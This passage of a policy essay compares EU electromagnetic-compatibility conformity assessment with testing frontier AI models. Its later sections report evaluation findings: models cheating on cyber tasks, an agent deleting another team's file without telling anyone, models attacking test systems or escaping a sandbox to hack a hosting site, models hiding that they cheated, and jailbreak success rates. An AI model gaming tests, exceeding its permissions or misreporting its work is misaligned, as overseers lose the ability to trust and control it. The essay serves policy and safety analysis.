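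Six weeks is still a long delay for a company racing its competitors. Assessors could shorten it by doing much of the work in advance. If they already knew the company's security, test methods and decision-making, as they would under Brundage's proposal to audit organisations, they could concentrate on what was new in each model. A minor update might then need only a few days. A much more capable model would take longer to assess, but the extra time would be most useful there.

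Legislators would still have to decide what happens when no assessor is available. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer go ahead without one if a public search finds no qualified evaluator. That is convenient while the profession is small, but it gives developers little reason to help it grow. If they had to wait, they would have a strong reason to pay for more assessors, though they would also press for more lenient ones.

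## The case for letting the existence of a standard decide who assesses

A law can use both self-declaration and outside certification within one class of products. It can let the maker declare compliance where a recognised standard exists and the maker has followed it, and require certification by an outside body in every other case. The idea is that a published standard leaves little to the maker's judgement, so an outside assessment is worth more where there is no standard.

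EU law on EMC followed this rule from 1992 to 2007. Legislators then dropped it for ordinary equipment but kept it for parts of radio law, and in 2024 they wrote it into the AI Act for biometric systems such as face recognition. If they applied it to frontier AI today, every new model would go to an outside assessor, because no European standard covers the dangers people worry about with such models.

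### The routes in the 1989 directive

The EU's first law on EMC was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/336/EEC* (1989). Under Article 10, the route depended on the product and on how the maker had worked:

- A maker that had applied the relevant standards signed a declaration of conformity and needed nobody else.
- A maker that had applied them only in part, or not at all, or had none to apply, needed a report or certificate from a "competent body". This was an organisation that met set conditions on skill and independence. The report went into a file that authorities could inspect for ten years.
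- A maker of radio transmitters or telecommunications terminals, such as telephones, needed a type-examination certificate from a notified body, even if it had applied every standard. Transmitters meant only for radio amateurs were exempt.

A maker of desk lamps could therefore declare conformity on its own. A maker of printing presses too large for any test chamber had to involve a competent body, and a maker of walkie-talkies needed a certificate.

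Self-declaration was the normal route under EU EMC law from the start. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) reports that manufacturers used it, by applying harmonised standards, in 95% of cases. The Commission's 2023 evaluation of EMC law describes the end of "mandatory use of a notified body" as a notable change in 2004, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that nobody had been allowed to self-declare before then.

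Legislators in 1989 knew that many standards did not exist yet. They let approved national standards fill gaps, and until the end of 1992 a maker with no standard to apply could follow its own country's existing rules. The directive became compulsory for all equipment only in 1996. Member states and the Commission could also challenge a standard that fell short of the essential requirements, and a challenge could lead to the standard's removal from the official list.

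According to the 2002 proposal, EMC practice allowed an assessment body that belonged to a manufacturer to qualify under certain conditions, and the Commission intended to let this continue.

### Why legislators dropped the rule

In 1998 the EMC directive went through a European simplification programme called SLIM. *SLIMming down the EMC Directive* (Imeson, 1999) describes a review panel of five legislators and five industry experts, which made 20 recommendations. After several years of consultation, the Commission proposed letting makers assess their own products in all cases.

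The European Commission's proposal gave two main reasons for no longer requiring an outside body when a maker had not applied harmonised standards. Such standards now existed for almost all apparatus, so the requirement affected few products. Experience had also shown that not applying a standard "cannot be considered as an appropriate criterion" for requiring an outside body. The proposal does not describe this experience, but the point is plausible. A maker usually departs from a standard because its machine is too big or too new for the prescribed test, and neither size nor novelty makes it more likely to disturb a radio.

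Cost was a weak reason for ending the compulsory use of outside bodies. The consultancy Risk & Policy Analysts studied the costs and benefits of a draft of the revision for the Commission in 2002, then assessed its effects on Britain a year later. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electromagnetic Compatibility Regulations 2006* (2006) reproduces the British assessment, which estimated that the change would save €55,000 a year across the United Kingdom. Complying with EMC law cost British industry about €1 billion a year. The consultants found the British benefit roughly in line with the country's share of EU production, about 12%, so the saving across the EU was probably under half a million euros a year.

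This is partly because some makers planned to keep using outside bodies anyway, for instance to settle disputes. But a rule that cost so little could not have been much of a burden on industry. The EU-wide study also predicted that national authorities would have to spend more on technical expertise once makers consulted outside bodies less. Given how few products authorities now inspect, they may never have gained that expertise.

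One British enforcement authority thought interference problems might increase without the old rule. But the British authorities traced most interference to makers who misunderstood the essential requirements, used the wrong standard, or failed to retest a product after changing its design. The old rule would have caught few of these mistakes. A maker that picked the wrong standard, for example, would still believe it had applied one and would sign the declaration.

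Even the word "applied" was open to interpretation. An early version of the revision would have held makers more strictly to the test methods in the standards they claimed to follow. British companies said they took a more pragmatic approach, so some of the 95% who self-declared had evidently not run the tests exactly as written. The consultants estimated that a strict reading could cost British companies up to £150 million, and the Department of Trade and Industry had the wording moved from the body of the directive to its preamble, where it has less force.

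The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/108/EC* (2004), which replaced the old law in July 2007, made assessment by an outside body optional for all apparatus. The joint testing campaigns allow only a rough comparison of the two periods. A larger share of products met the emissions limits in the first two campaigns, which covered energy-saving lamps and power tools, than in any of the next four. But the later campaigns covered different products, and most makers of lamps and power tools would have self-declared under the old rule too, so removing that rule probably explains little of the drop.

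### Where the rule survives

If the Rotterdam company added Wi-Fi to its USB hub, it would face the old rule again, because the hub would then fall under the 2014 Radio Equipment Directive, as amended (European Union, 2024). Under Article 17, the company may always assess the hub's electrical safety and EMC itself. It may assess efficient use of the radio spectrum, and extra duties such as protecting personal data, only if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must choose between a type examination and a quality system that a notified body approves, but only for the requirements that the standards leave open.

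EU legislators no longer let the existence of a standard decide who assesses interference, but they still do this for transmission. One likely reason is that a transmitter emits radio waves on purpose, and a badly designed one can block a frequency that other people depend on.

There is little sign that the rule has made radio makers more careful. In the Lithuanian regulator's 2021 tests, radio equipment failed three times as often as ordinary electrical apparatus. Both samples were small and skewed towards suspicious products, and radio equipment has to meet more requirements. Still, a maker can avoid the notified body by stating that it followed the standards, and nobody checks that statement before sale.

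Article 43(1) of the AI Act applies the rule to biometric systems. A developer that has applied harmonised standards for requirements such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if those standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. It must also use one if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part. Where standards are missing, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" to replace them.

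The Act does not extend the rule to the other sensitive uses in Annex III, so legislators seem to have treated it as an extra precaution for one field they found especially worrying.

### Powerline adapters and the wait for a standard

New kinds of product tend to arrive before they have a standard. Powerline adapters show what can happen before and after one is written.

A powerline adapter deliberately sends its internet signal over mains wiring that was not designed to contain it, whereas an ordinary appliance disturbs the mains by accident. General standards for computer equipment suited such a device poorly. A dedicated standard with its own limits, EN 50561-1, followed in 2013, but makers could still rely on the general standards until October 2016.

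Under the 1989 rule, a maker of powerline adapters with no suitable standard to follow would have needed a report from a competent body. After 2007 it could choose its own method and declare that its adapters complied. This presumably made things easier for careless companies, although nobody seems to have counted how many took advantage of it. Some people told the European Commission that new technology keeps causing interference until somebody issues a standard. In its evaluation, the Commission lists powerline adapters among the products that still cause trouble and notes that they often lack filters.

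The standard did not solve the problem. When EMC ADCO tested adapters in 2018, five years after the standard appeared, only 17% of the 46 products complied overall. The authorities also compared products by the date on the maker's declaration. Of the 25 declared before the older standards expired in October 2016, 4 met the emissions limits. Of the 13 declared later, when makers had to use the new standard, 1 did. The samples are too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement.

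This counts against letting the existence of a standard decide who assesses. In 2018 that rule would have let nearly all these makers self-declare, because a standard existed and they said they had followed it. It would have required an outside body only for a newer type of adapter that also sends signals over the earth wire, for which the standards committee was still drafting limits. The rule addresses missing standards but does nothing about makers who ignore an existing standard, which was by far the larger problem among the adapters.

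### European AI standards in December 2026

Writing a standard for AI has taken longer than developing several generations of models. According to a timetable published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission requested standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. Joint Technical Committee 21 of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is responsible for drafting them.

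Normally, a draft standard goes to national members and other interested parties for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and then to a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 that the delayed AI standards can be published without the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee deals with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

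The standards with a traceable status had got this far by December 2026:

- Quality management is the most advanced. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption for the standard, EN 18286, and 14 October as the date when it took effect as a harmonised standard.
- Risk management was still a draft in May, when CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members for enquiry.
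- Cybersecurity reached the same stage that month, and the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists the other subjects that companion standards are meant to cover: data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and the assessment procedure. All come from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

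A quality management standard is more about the company than the product. It can require a developer to have a testing procedure and named people responsible for it, but a developer could follow the procedure perfectly and still build a bad system. EN 18286 alone also wouldn't let a maker of face-recognition software avoid a notified body, because Article 43(1) concerns standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and quality management is a separate duty. If the high-risk rules applied today, the company would need a notified body, but the missing standards may be ready before those rules start in December 2027.

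None of this work sets a measurable limit for a frontier model. The AI Act allows for one, because a harmonised standard could also give developers of general-purpose models a presumption of conformity with their duties. No such standard exists, so developers rely on the Code of Practice.

The cybersecurity draft comes closest to providing a usable test. According to its catalogue entry, it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given aim related to vulnerability. However, it concerns attacks on AI systems, so a developer could use something like it to check how well it protects a model from theft, but not how much the model would help a criminal hack into a hospital's computers.

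### A frontier model under the rule

Suppose a developer finishes a new model this month and the law lets it self-declare only where a recognised standard exists. It would look for a standard covering each of its duties under the Act, and would find none for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control. An outside assessor would then have to assess all of the model's dangerous capabilities, as well as the developer's safeguards and its protection of the model's weights.

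That is stricter than any rule now in force in the EU or the United States. It would also remove the Code of Practice's exceptions for models that resemble an earlier one and for cases where a search finds no qualified assessor. For now, supporting this middle position means in practice supporting outside certification, with its difficulties over access, payment and staff.

Developers would take over assessment from outside bodies gradually, as standards appeared. Radio law already works this way, with a notified body examining only the requirements that standards do not cover. The protection of model weights might be the first area to change, because companies have long experience of securing valuable files. Once the Commission had cited a suitable standard, developers could declare their own compliance in that area, and outside assessors would have more time for biological risks and cyberattacks.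 Legislators would not need to decide in advance which risks developers can be trusted to assess.

The difficulty is that the rule would bring in outside assessors before a standard exists, when they have the least to go on. A competent body in the 1990s had no exact standard for an oversized printing press, but it could use standards for smaller machines and decades of experience with radio noise to make a reasonable estimate of what would disturb a neighbour. An AI assessor would have to judge a model against tiers that the developer wrote, or against its own opinion.

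That objection is serious, but the alternative is to leave the same judgement to a company that loses money if the answer is no. The rule also suits frontier AI better than it suited EMC in one respect. The Commission could drop it for electrical goods because the absence of a standard was no sign of danger. Standards for frontier AI are missing largely because nobody yet agrees on how to measure the danger or how much of it to accept, which is a much stronger reason for outside assessment.

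### Who writes the standards

The main objection to the rule is that it lets industry decide when it needs outside assessment. Private organisations write harmonised standards, and most of the engineers who understand the subject work for companies that can pay them to attend meetings. If a published standard releases every developer from outside assessment, developers have a strong incentive to get one published quickly and keep it undemanding.

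The EMC record gives this some support. Some people consulted for the European Commission's evaluation thought the emissions limits were too lax, and the Commission suggested that some might need tightening now that homes contain so many more devices. People outside industry seldom have the resources to argue about such limits. Only three national consumer associations answered the Commission's specialist survey, and the Commission explained that few consumer associations follow such a technical law.

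Frontier AI looks more exposed to the problem. Thousands of companies make electrical goods, and some of them suffer from the interference that others cause. A radio maker, for example, wants strict limits on interference from power supplies. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their interests are mostly the same when it comes to how much danger is acceptable before release. Skipping the formal vote makes the problem worse, because a critic who spots a weak requirement during the enquiry may have to wait until the next edition for a correction.

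Defenders of the system reply that the process is more open than it looks. CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) keeps outsiders informed so that more of them can take part. This helps people who have time to read drafts, but it does not give a consumer group the staff or test results of a large AI company.

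A better reply is that the European Commission, not industry, makes the final decision. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each AI standard after publication and cites it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. Without that citation, this rule would not allow self-declaration.

The Commission used this power in January 2025, when it cited, with restrictions, three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment. One restriction withholds the presumption of conformity from devices that let users go without a password. A company that wants to sell such a device has to take it to a notified body, even if it has followed the standard fully.

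A password is easy to judge, but the Commission would find it much harder to tell whether a proposed limit on a model's skill in biology was too generous. It would probably have to ask people who work, or used to work, for developers, so the AI Office would need independent evaluators of its own before anyone could rely on this safeguard.

Legislators could also make the condition harder to meet by allowing self-declaration only under a standard that states both a test method and a result that counts as failure. A standard for good management would then not be enough. Whether anyone can write such a test-based standard for frontier AI depends on how well its risks can be measured.

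It would also help if the Commission's citation of a standard expired after, say, two years. The first AI standard took more than three years from request to adoption, so a limit could be out of date soon after the Commission cites it. With an expiry date, developers would have to get the standard renewed or go back to outside assessors, which would give them a reason to keep it up to date. The Commission could also regularly ask for something stricter.

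## Whether frontier AI risks can be tested as electrical emissions are

Emissions standards for electrical goods specify a test and the result that counts as failure. Assessing frontier AI would need something similar, however the work is divided. A developer that declares its own compliance needs a result to declare, a certifier needs one to check, and an authority that examines a product after release must be able to repeat the measurement. Such tests seem possible for some AI risks, but not yet for the ones that worry people most.

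### Measuring a hub's emissions

Suppose the Rotterdam company's engineer books a day at a laboratory to measure her USB hub's radiated emissions, the noise that leaves it through the air. She would go through roughly these steps:

1. She puts the hub in a semi-anechoic chamber, a metal room that keeps broadcast signals out. Absorbent material on the walls and ceiling prevents most reflections, but the floor still reflects, much as the ground would outdoors.
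2. She sets up the worst-case configuration she has already identified. The rules for positioning the equipment and its cables come from CISPR's *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment*. CISPR is the international committee on radio interference, and European emissions standards largely follow its work.
3. She places an antenna 3 or 10 metres away.
4. She rotates the hub and moves the antenna up and down, because the noise is stronger in some directions and at some heights. Between 1 and 6 gigahertz, the antenna must scan continuously from 1 to 4 metres, according to Rohde & Schwarz's *Keeping Up with Changes to EMI Test* (2021).
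5. A receiver sweeps through the frequencies. Below 1 gigahertz it uses a quasi-peak detector, which gives less weight to pulses that come rarely, since an occasional click annoys a radio listener less than a steady buzz. Above 1 gigahertz it records the peak.
6. She compares the highest readings with the limit line, which shows the highest permitted level at each frequency.

A separate test measures the noise that the hub sends back along its mains lead. EMC ADCO had authorities run both tests in the hub campaign. They measured radiated emissions from 30 megahertz to 6 gigahertz.

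ETSI (2015) gives the limits for household equipment, known as class B. At 10 metres, the hub's field may not exceed 30 dBµV/m (decibels above one microvolt per metre) at frequencies up to 230 megahertz, or 37 dBµV/m (about 71 microvolts per metre) from 230 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. If the engineer measures at 3 metres, both limits rise by 10 decibels, about what one would expect if the field weakens in proportion to distance.

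The 10 metres match the standards' definition of a domestic environment, which is one where people may use a radio or television within that distance of the equipment. The limit therefore roughly describes the emissions that would reach a neighbour's radio. Equipment intended for other places (class A) may emit 10 decibels more, but its instructions must warn that it can cause interference in a home.

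Suppose the engineer measures at 3 metres and the highest reading is 46 dBµV/m, at 480 megahertz. The limit at that frequency and distance is 47 dBµV/m, so the hub passes by 1 decibel. In microvolts per metre, the reading is about 200 and the limit is about 224.

CISPR's standard on measurement uncertainty, which appears in Japanese in *無線周波妨害波及びイミュニティ測定装置の技術的条件* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the uncertainty of such a reading at 6.3 decibels either way for small equipment at this distance in this kind of chamber. The committee estimated the errors from sources such as the antenna, the receiver and the connecting cable, took the square root of the sum of their squares, and doubled the result to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The hub's true field is therefore probably between 39.7 and 52.3 dBµV/m, or 97 and 412 microvolts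 per metre. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true field exceeds the limit is about 38%.

The hub passes despite the uncertainty in the measurement. Under the CISPR rule, a laboratory whose uncertainty is no more than 6.3 decibels compares its reading directly with the limit. A laboratory with greater uncertainty must first add the excess over 6.3 to its reading. If the uncertainty here were 8 decibels, the engineer would have to add 1.7 to her reading of 46, and the hub would fail at 47.7. The measurement is still uncertain, but the rule settles who bears the risk of a wrong result, and two people who accept the same reading must reach the same verdict.

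The 6.3 decibel figure also leaves out variation from the hub itself or from a loosely specified cable layout. Estimates of the total are open to dispute. According to a note in the British edition of CISPR (2014), the UK committee voted against an amendment partly because it thought a calculated 5.5 decibels was very low for a measurement with a cable connected.

### Judging a production line from a few units

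Measuring one hub's emissions gives only weak evidence about the next 100,000 hubs. CISPR's *Specification for radio disturbance and immunity measuring apparatus and methods* (2004) addresses this with the "80%/80% rule", which requires tests to give 80% confidence that at least 80% of the units comply. A European standard listed by EVS (2022), the Estonian standards body, has the same rule.

The usual method needs five units. The company takes the average of the five readings and adds 1.52 times their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The total must not exceed the limit. Here are two invented batches of hubs, measured at a frequency where the limit is 47:

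| Batch | Readings (dBµV/m) | Average | Standard deviation | Average + 1.52 × standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41, 42, 43, 44, 45 | 43 | 1.6 | 45.4 | Pass |
| B | 38, 40, 45, 46, 46 | 43 | 3.7 | 48.7 | Fail |

No tested hub in batch B is over the limit, and their average is the same as batch A's. The batch fails because its hubs vary so much that too many of the untested ones might be over. CISPR acknowledges that this method can reject a good product when one or two readings are unusually low, and it lets the company measure more units and combine the results.

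A simpler method only counts failures. A product passes if none of seven units exceeds the limit, or at most one of 14, or at most two of 20. If 80% of the hubs complied, seven picked at random would all pass about 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power), so seven passes give roughly 80% confidence that the true share is at least 80%. A company can also begin with a single unit, provided it keeps testing others picked at random from production.

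All these methods allow up to a fifth of the hubs to exceed the limit, which seems reasonable if the result is interference on a few more radios.

### What makes the result decisive

The hub's test can settle an argument between a maker and an authority because it has four properties:

- It measures a physical quantity that is closely tied to the harm.
- Everyone uses the same limit.
- Another competent laboratory should get a similar reading.
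- The hub behaves in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

AI evaluations have each of these only in part.

### A score in place of a physical quantity

An emissions test measures the field at 10 metres, which is roughly what disturbs a neighbour's radio. According to the Japanese ministry's text, any standard test simplifies real life but must remain meaningful, in that products that pass should statistically perform better over their lifetimes. CISPR can use statistics on interference complaints and models of radio reception to help it choose limits that meet this condition.

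An AI evaluation usually produces a score that stands for something the evaluator cannot measure directly. A typical cybersecurity test hides a string of characters, the "flag", inside a simulated computer network. The model has to break in to reach the flag, so evaluators treat each flag it reaches as evidence that it could break into a real network.

The model can also find the flag in other ways. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 23 such tasks to 22 frontier models and audited every attempt. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for instance, searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the files that ran the test. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

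EMC engineers had a similar problem, because broadcast signals are hard to separate from a product's own noise in an antenna's readings. They solved it by building shielded chambers. AI evaluators can cut a test off from the internet, which would stop the model from searching for answers online. But the model could still find an answer stored inside the test system, and the test would be less realistic, because a criminal's model would have internet access.

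Even an honest score of 26.1% would not show how many hospitals a criminal could attack with the model's help. To find out, evaluators would have to compare many models' scores with the damage people later did with those models. Serious damage is, fortunately, too rare for good statistics, so evaluators have to rely on expert judgement to link scores to damage. CISPR could partly check the corresponding link for electrical emissions against complaints.

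### Limits that nobody has set

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of "reward hacking", its term for agents that cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

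Customers can use these figures to choose between models, but a regulator could not use them to reject one, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows rates without a threshold, and no standards body has set one. Most people would presumably call 62.8% unacceptable and 0.8% fairly good, but there is no published limit for judging whether Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, or its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%, is good enough for release.

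One obstacle is that the right limit depends on how people use the model, and uses vary much more than the distance between a hub and a radio. Cheating on 0.8% of tasks, or about one in 125, might be tolerable in an agent that drafts reports for someone to check, but not in one that manages a hospital's medicine orders overnight.

Limits on misuse also need to account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons put an attack's chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at 1.4% per attempt. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 13% over 10 attempts and 51% over 50. These estimates may be too low, because in practice attackers learn from each failure. A limit per attempt is therefore of little use unless it comes with a rule on how soon the developer must notice and block the attacker.

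According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan wants its tracker to help developers agree on common safety standards. This could work much as it did for electrical emissions, since committees can hardly set a limit before they know what products achieve. But they might make the limit too lenient by choosing one that most current models can pass.

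### Whether another laboratory would get the same score

An uncertainty of 6.3 decibels is roughly a factor of two in field strength, so emissions tests are not very precise either. But EMC engineers know how large the error is and where most of it comes from. AI scores can shift by as much or more when the evaluator changes something that no standard specifies.

The software and tools around the model are one example. For dangerous abilities, the set-up that gives the highest score matters most, because a capable criminal will look for it too. This set-up is the equivalent of the worst-case configuration in an emissions test. The engineer could list 256 configurations of her hub and had good physical reasons to pick out a few, but an evaluator can't list every prompt, tool and piece of software that someone might combine with a model. People also invent new ones after the test.

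The wording of the instructions also affects the results. Kouremetis repeated his tests with a plain request to solve the tasks legitimately, and then with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. His measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. Two laboratories that differed only in their instructions could therefore report cheating rates that differ by a factor of almost four.

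Auditors may also disagree about what they have seen. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Earlier, one audit had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of test logs. Some of the gap comes from different models and denominators, since NIST's figure covers all logs and the other two cover only successes, but the gap is still far too wide for a regulator who wants one number.

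Results also vary between testing organisations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. Gray Swan's later tests reversed the order, with OpenAI's best model at 0.8% and Anthropic's best at 4.1%. The models and tasks differed, so both results may be right, but neither gives a general cheating rate for a company's models.

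Results vary less when the set-up stays the same. For the OpenAI model that tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points if the runs are independent. That is small enough to distinguish the best of AISI's five models from the worst, but not to tell the middle ones apart. A standard that fixed the tasks, instructions, software and scoring could probably make AI tests about as repeatable as emissions tests, but it would not make them more realistic.

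### Models that react to the test

A hub can't make its own reading look better unless someone designs it to. Volkswagen, for example, built cars that detected when they were being tested. An AI model acts on its surroundings during an evaluation, and sometimes on the evaluation itself.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. All the models AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, though nobody had prompted them to. Some attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on, and some probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer.

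In one case, staff had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's test system, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Testing how dangerous an AI model is can evidently be dangerous itself, unlike measuring a device's emissions in an EMC chamber. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

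When AISI asked models about cheating in its experiments, they did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

AISI therefore uses a second AI model to read the records of each run, and its staff also review the records by hand before publishing capability scores. This checking is slow, and because the model misses some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its capability scores, but it cannot be sure. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

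A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic has investigated this on BrowseComp, a test of web research, according to the podcast notes in Wilson's *What I learned from cheating clankers* (2026). If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the evaluator will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. If it holds back on a test of dangerous skills, the evaluator will underestimate those skills, whereas cheating leads the evaluator to overestimate them.

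These errors can point in opposite directions, and nobody can yet estimate their size. CISPR could build its 6.3-decibel figure from separate estimates for the antenna, the receiver and other sources of uncertainty. Evaluators have no comparable way to estimate how far a model's behaviour in a test differs from its behaviour elsewhere, because they would have to observe the model in a setting that gave no sign of a test. Records from real use would help most, but they come only after release.

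### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose all of this has gone well. A developer asks its model in 1,000 different ways how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses every time.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million requests.

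This is the same arithmetic as in CISPR's test of seven hubs, with more trials and a stricter level of confidence. When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 1,000 would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

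Three million trials are possible. A computer can send the requests, and at 10 cents each they would cost $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Tasks that take an agent several hours would cost far more. A person or an automatic monitor also has to recognise the failures. If a monitor catches only four in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials with no detected failure is about 0.37% instead of 0.3%.

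The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 requests consisted of 100 different requests, each sent 10 times, and the model nearly always gave the same kind of answer to the same request. The developer would then have little more than 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound would be closer to 3%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the requests in the test resemble those in use. Someone who wants a nerve agent looks for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random. Gray Swan pays members of the public to look for such weaknesses, and its figures for one competition show how much the results depend on who is looking. In that competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others probably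 gave up early, but a developer that had hired all its testers from the unsuccessful three quarters would have recorded no successful attempts.

If someone posts a working attack online, thousands of people can use it the same day, and a failure that was extremely rare among ordinary requests becomes common. A fault in one hub doesn't spread to others, and even a design fault doesn't get worse because people have heard about it.

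### Where emissions tests fall short

The hub's test is a good guide to testing AI only within limits that EMC engineers know well. It covers one product at a time, under set conditions, and the harm it checks for is usually minor.

The limit applies to each product separately, but a radio picks up the noise of all of them together. Case studies in the European Commission's evaluation raised concerns about this cumulative effect, and the evaluation lists some low-quality LED lights among the products that still cause disturbance. Suppose an office ceiling has 20 identical lamps that each comply, at 3 decibels below the limit. If they all emit at the same frequency, at about the same distance from a radio and with unrelated timing, their combined power is 13 decibels higher than one lamp's. The total is then 10 decibels over the limit, or about three times the permitted field strength.

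Risks from AI systems can add up in a similar way. A criminal might divide a forbidden task into ten innocent-looking requests and send them to different models, each of which would pass its own test. A company might run hundreds of agents that behave well individually but compete for the same files when they run together.

The Commission's evaluation counts "ready-made connecting devices", such as finished cables with plugs, among the products known for interference, but the directive doesn't currently cover them. Testing cables alone would not help much, because a badly shielded cable causes interference only when a device sends a signal through it, and the amount depends on the device. Testing an AI model without the software around it has much the same limitation. An evaluator who uses a plain chat window learns little about what the model will do once a customer has connected it to a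 company's email and payment system.

The gap with the most serious consequences concerns functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls working correctly. A metal press, for example, may have a light beam that stops it when a worker's hand comes too close. If interference from a nearby motor disables the sensor, the worker could lose the hand. An immunity test exposes the press to a few standard disturbances, usually one at a time and on a new machine. It doesn't cover two disturbances at once, or a shield that has corroded for ten years.

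CISPR's 80%/80% rule can also apply to immunity tests, and it would accept a product even if a fifth of the units fell short. Nobody would accept that for the press. Testing alone also could not show that the press was safe. If the guard may fail dangerously no more than once in ten million hours, the maker would need about 30 million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, which would take a single press some 3,400 years.

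EU law leaves this problem to other legislation, including the laws on machinery and general product safety. Engineers working on it first analyse what could go wrong, then design the machine so that likely faults are harmless. They might add a second sensor of a different type, for example, or wire the press to stop whenever it loses the sensor's signal. They then use tests to check particular steps in this reasoning.

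The worst risks of frontier AI seem much closer to a malfunctioning machine press than to interference on a radio. That weakens the comparison with EMC, since electrical engineers don't rely on an emissions-style test when a failure could maim someone.

### AI risks that a test could settle

Some AI risks nevertheless suit testing quite well, especially those where failures are easy to recognise and happen often enough to be counted, and where a tester can do what a real user does.

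Refusal of clearly forbidden requests, such as those for chemical weapon instructions or sexual images of a real person, is probably the strongest case for testing AI risks as electrical emissions are tested. Experts will usually agree on whether an answer contains the forbidden material, and attackers in a test use the same methods as real attackers. Gray Swan has run its tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models, and it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

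A standards committee could use attack success rates to write a rule similar to CISPR's. Suppose it set a limit of one successful attack in 100 and required 95% confidence that a model was within it. A model would pass if it withstood 299 attacks without a failure, or if about 1,050 attacks produced no more than five. The attacks would come from a large private collection that an independent body kept up to date, and each developer would have to submit the version it intended to sell, with the same filters. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4%, would probably fail on chemical weapons, although its figure is the lowest of the three newest models for which Gray Swan's front page gives one. Someone would still have to justify the limit of one in 100.

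It is generally much easier to prove that a model can do something dangerous than to prove that it can't. A failed test would be firm evidence straight away, because the tester can show the authority the request and the answer, but a pass would go out of date as people found new attacks. In a hacking test, if a model breaks into a realistic network and an auditor confirms that it didn't cheat, nobody can reasonably claim that it lacks the ability. If it doesn't break in, it might still have succeeded with better software or a cleverer prompt.

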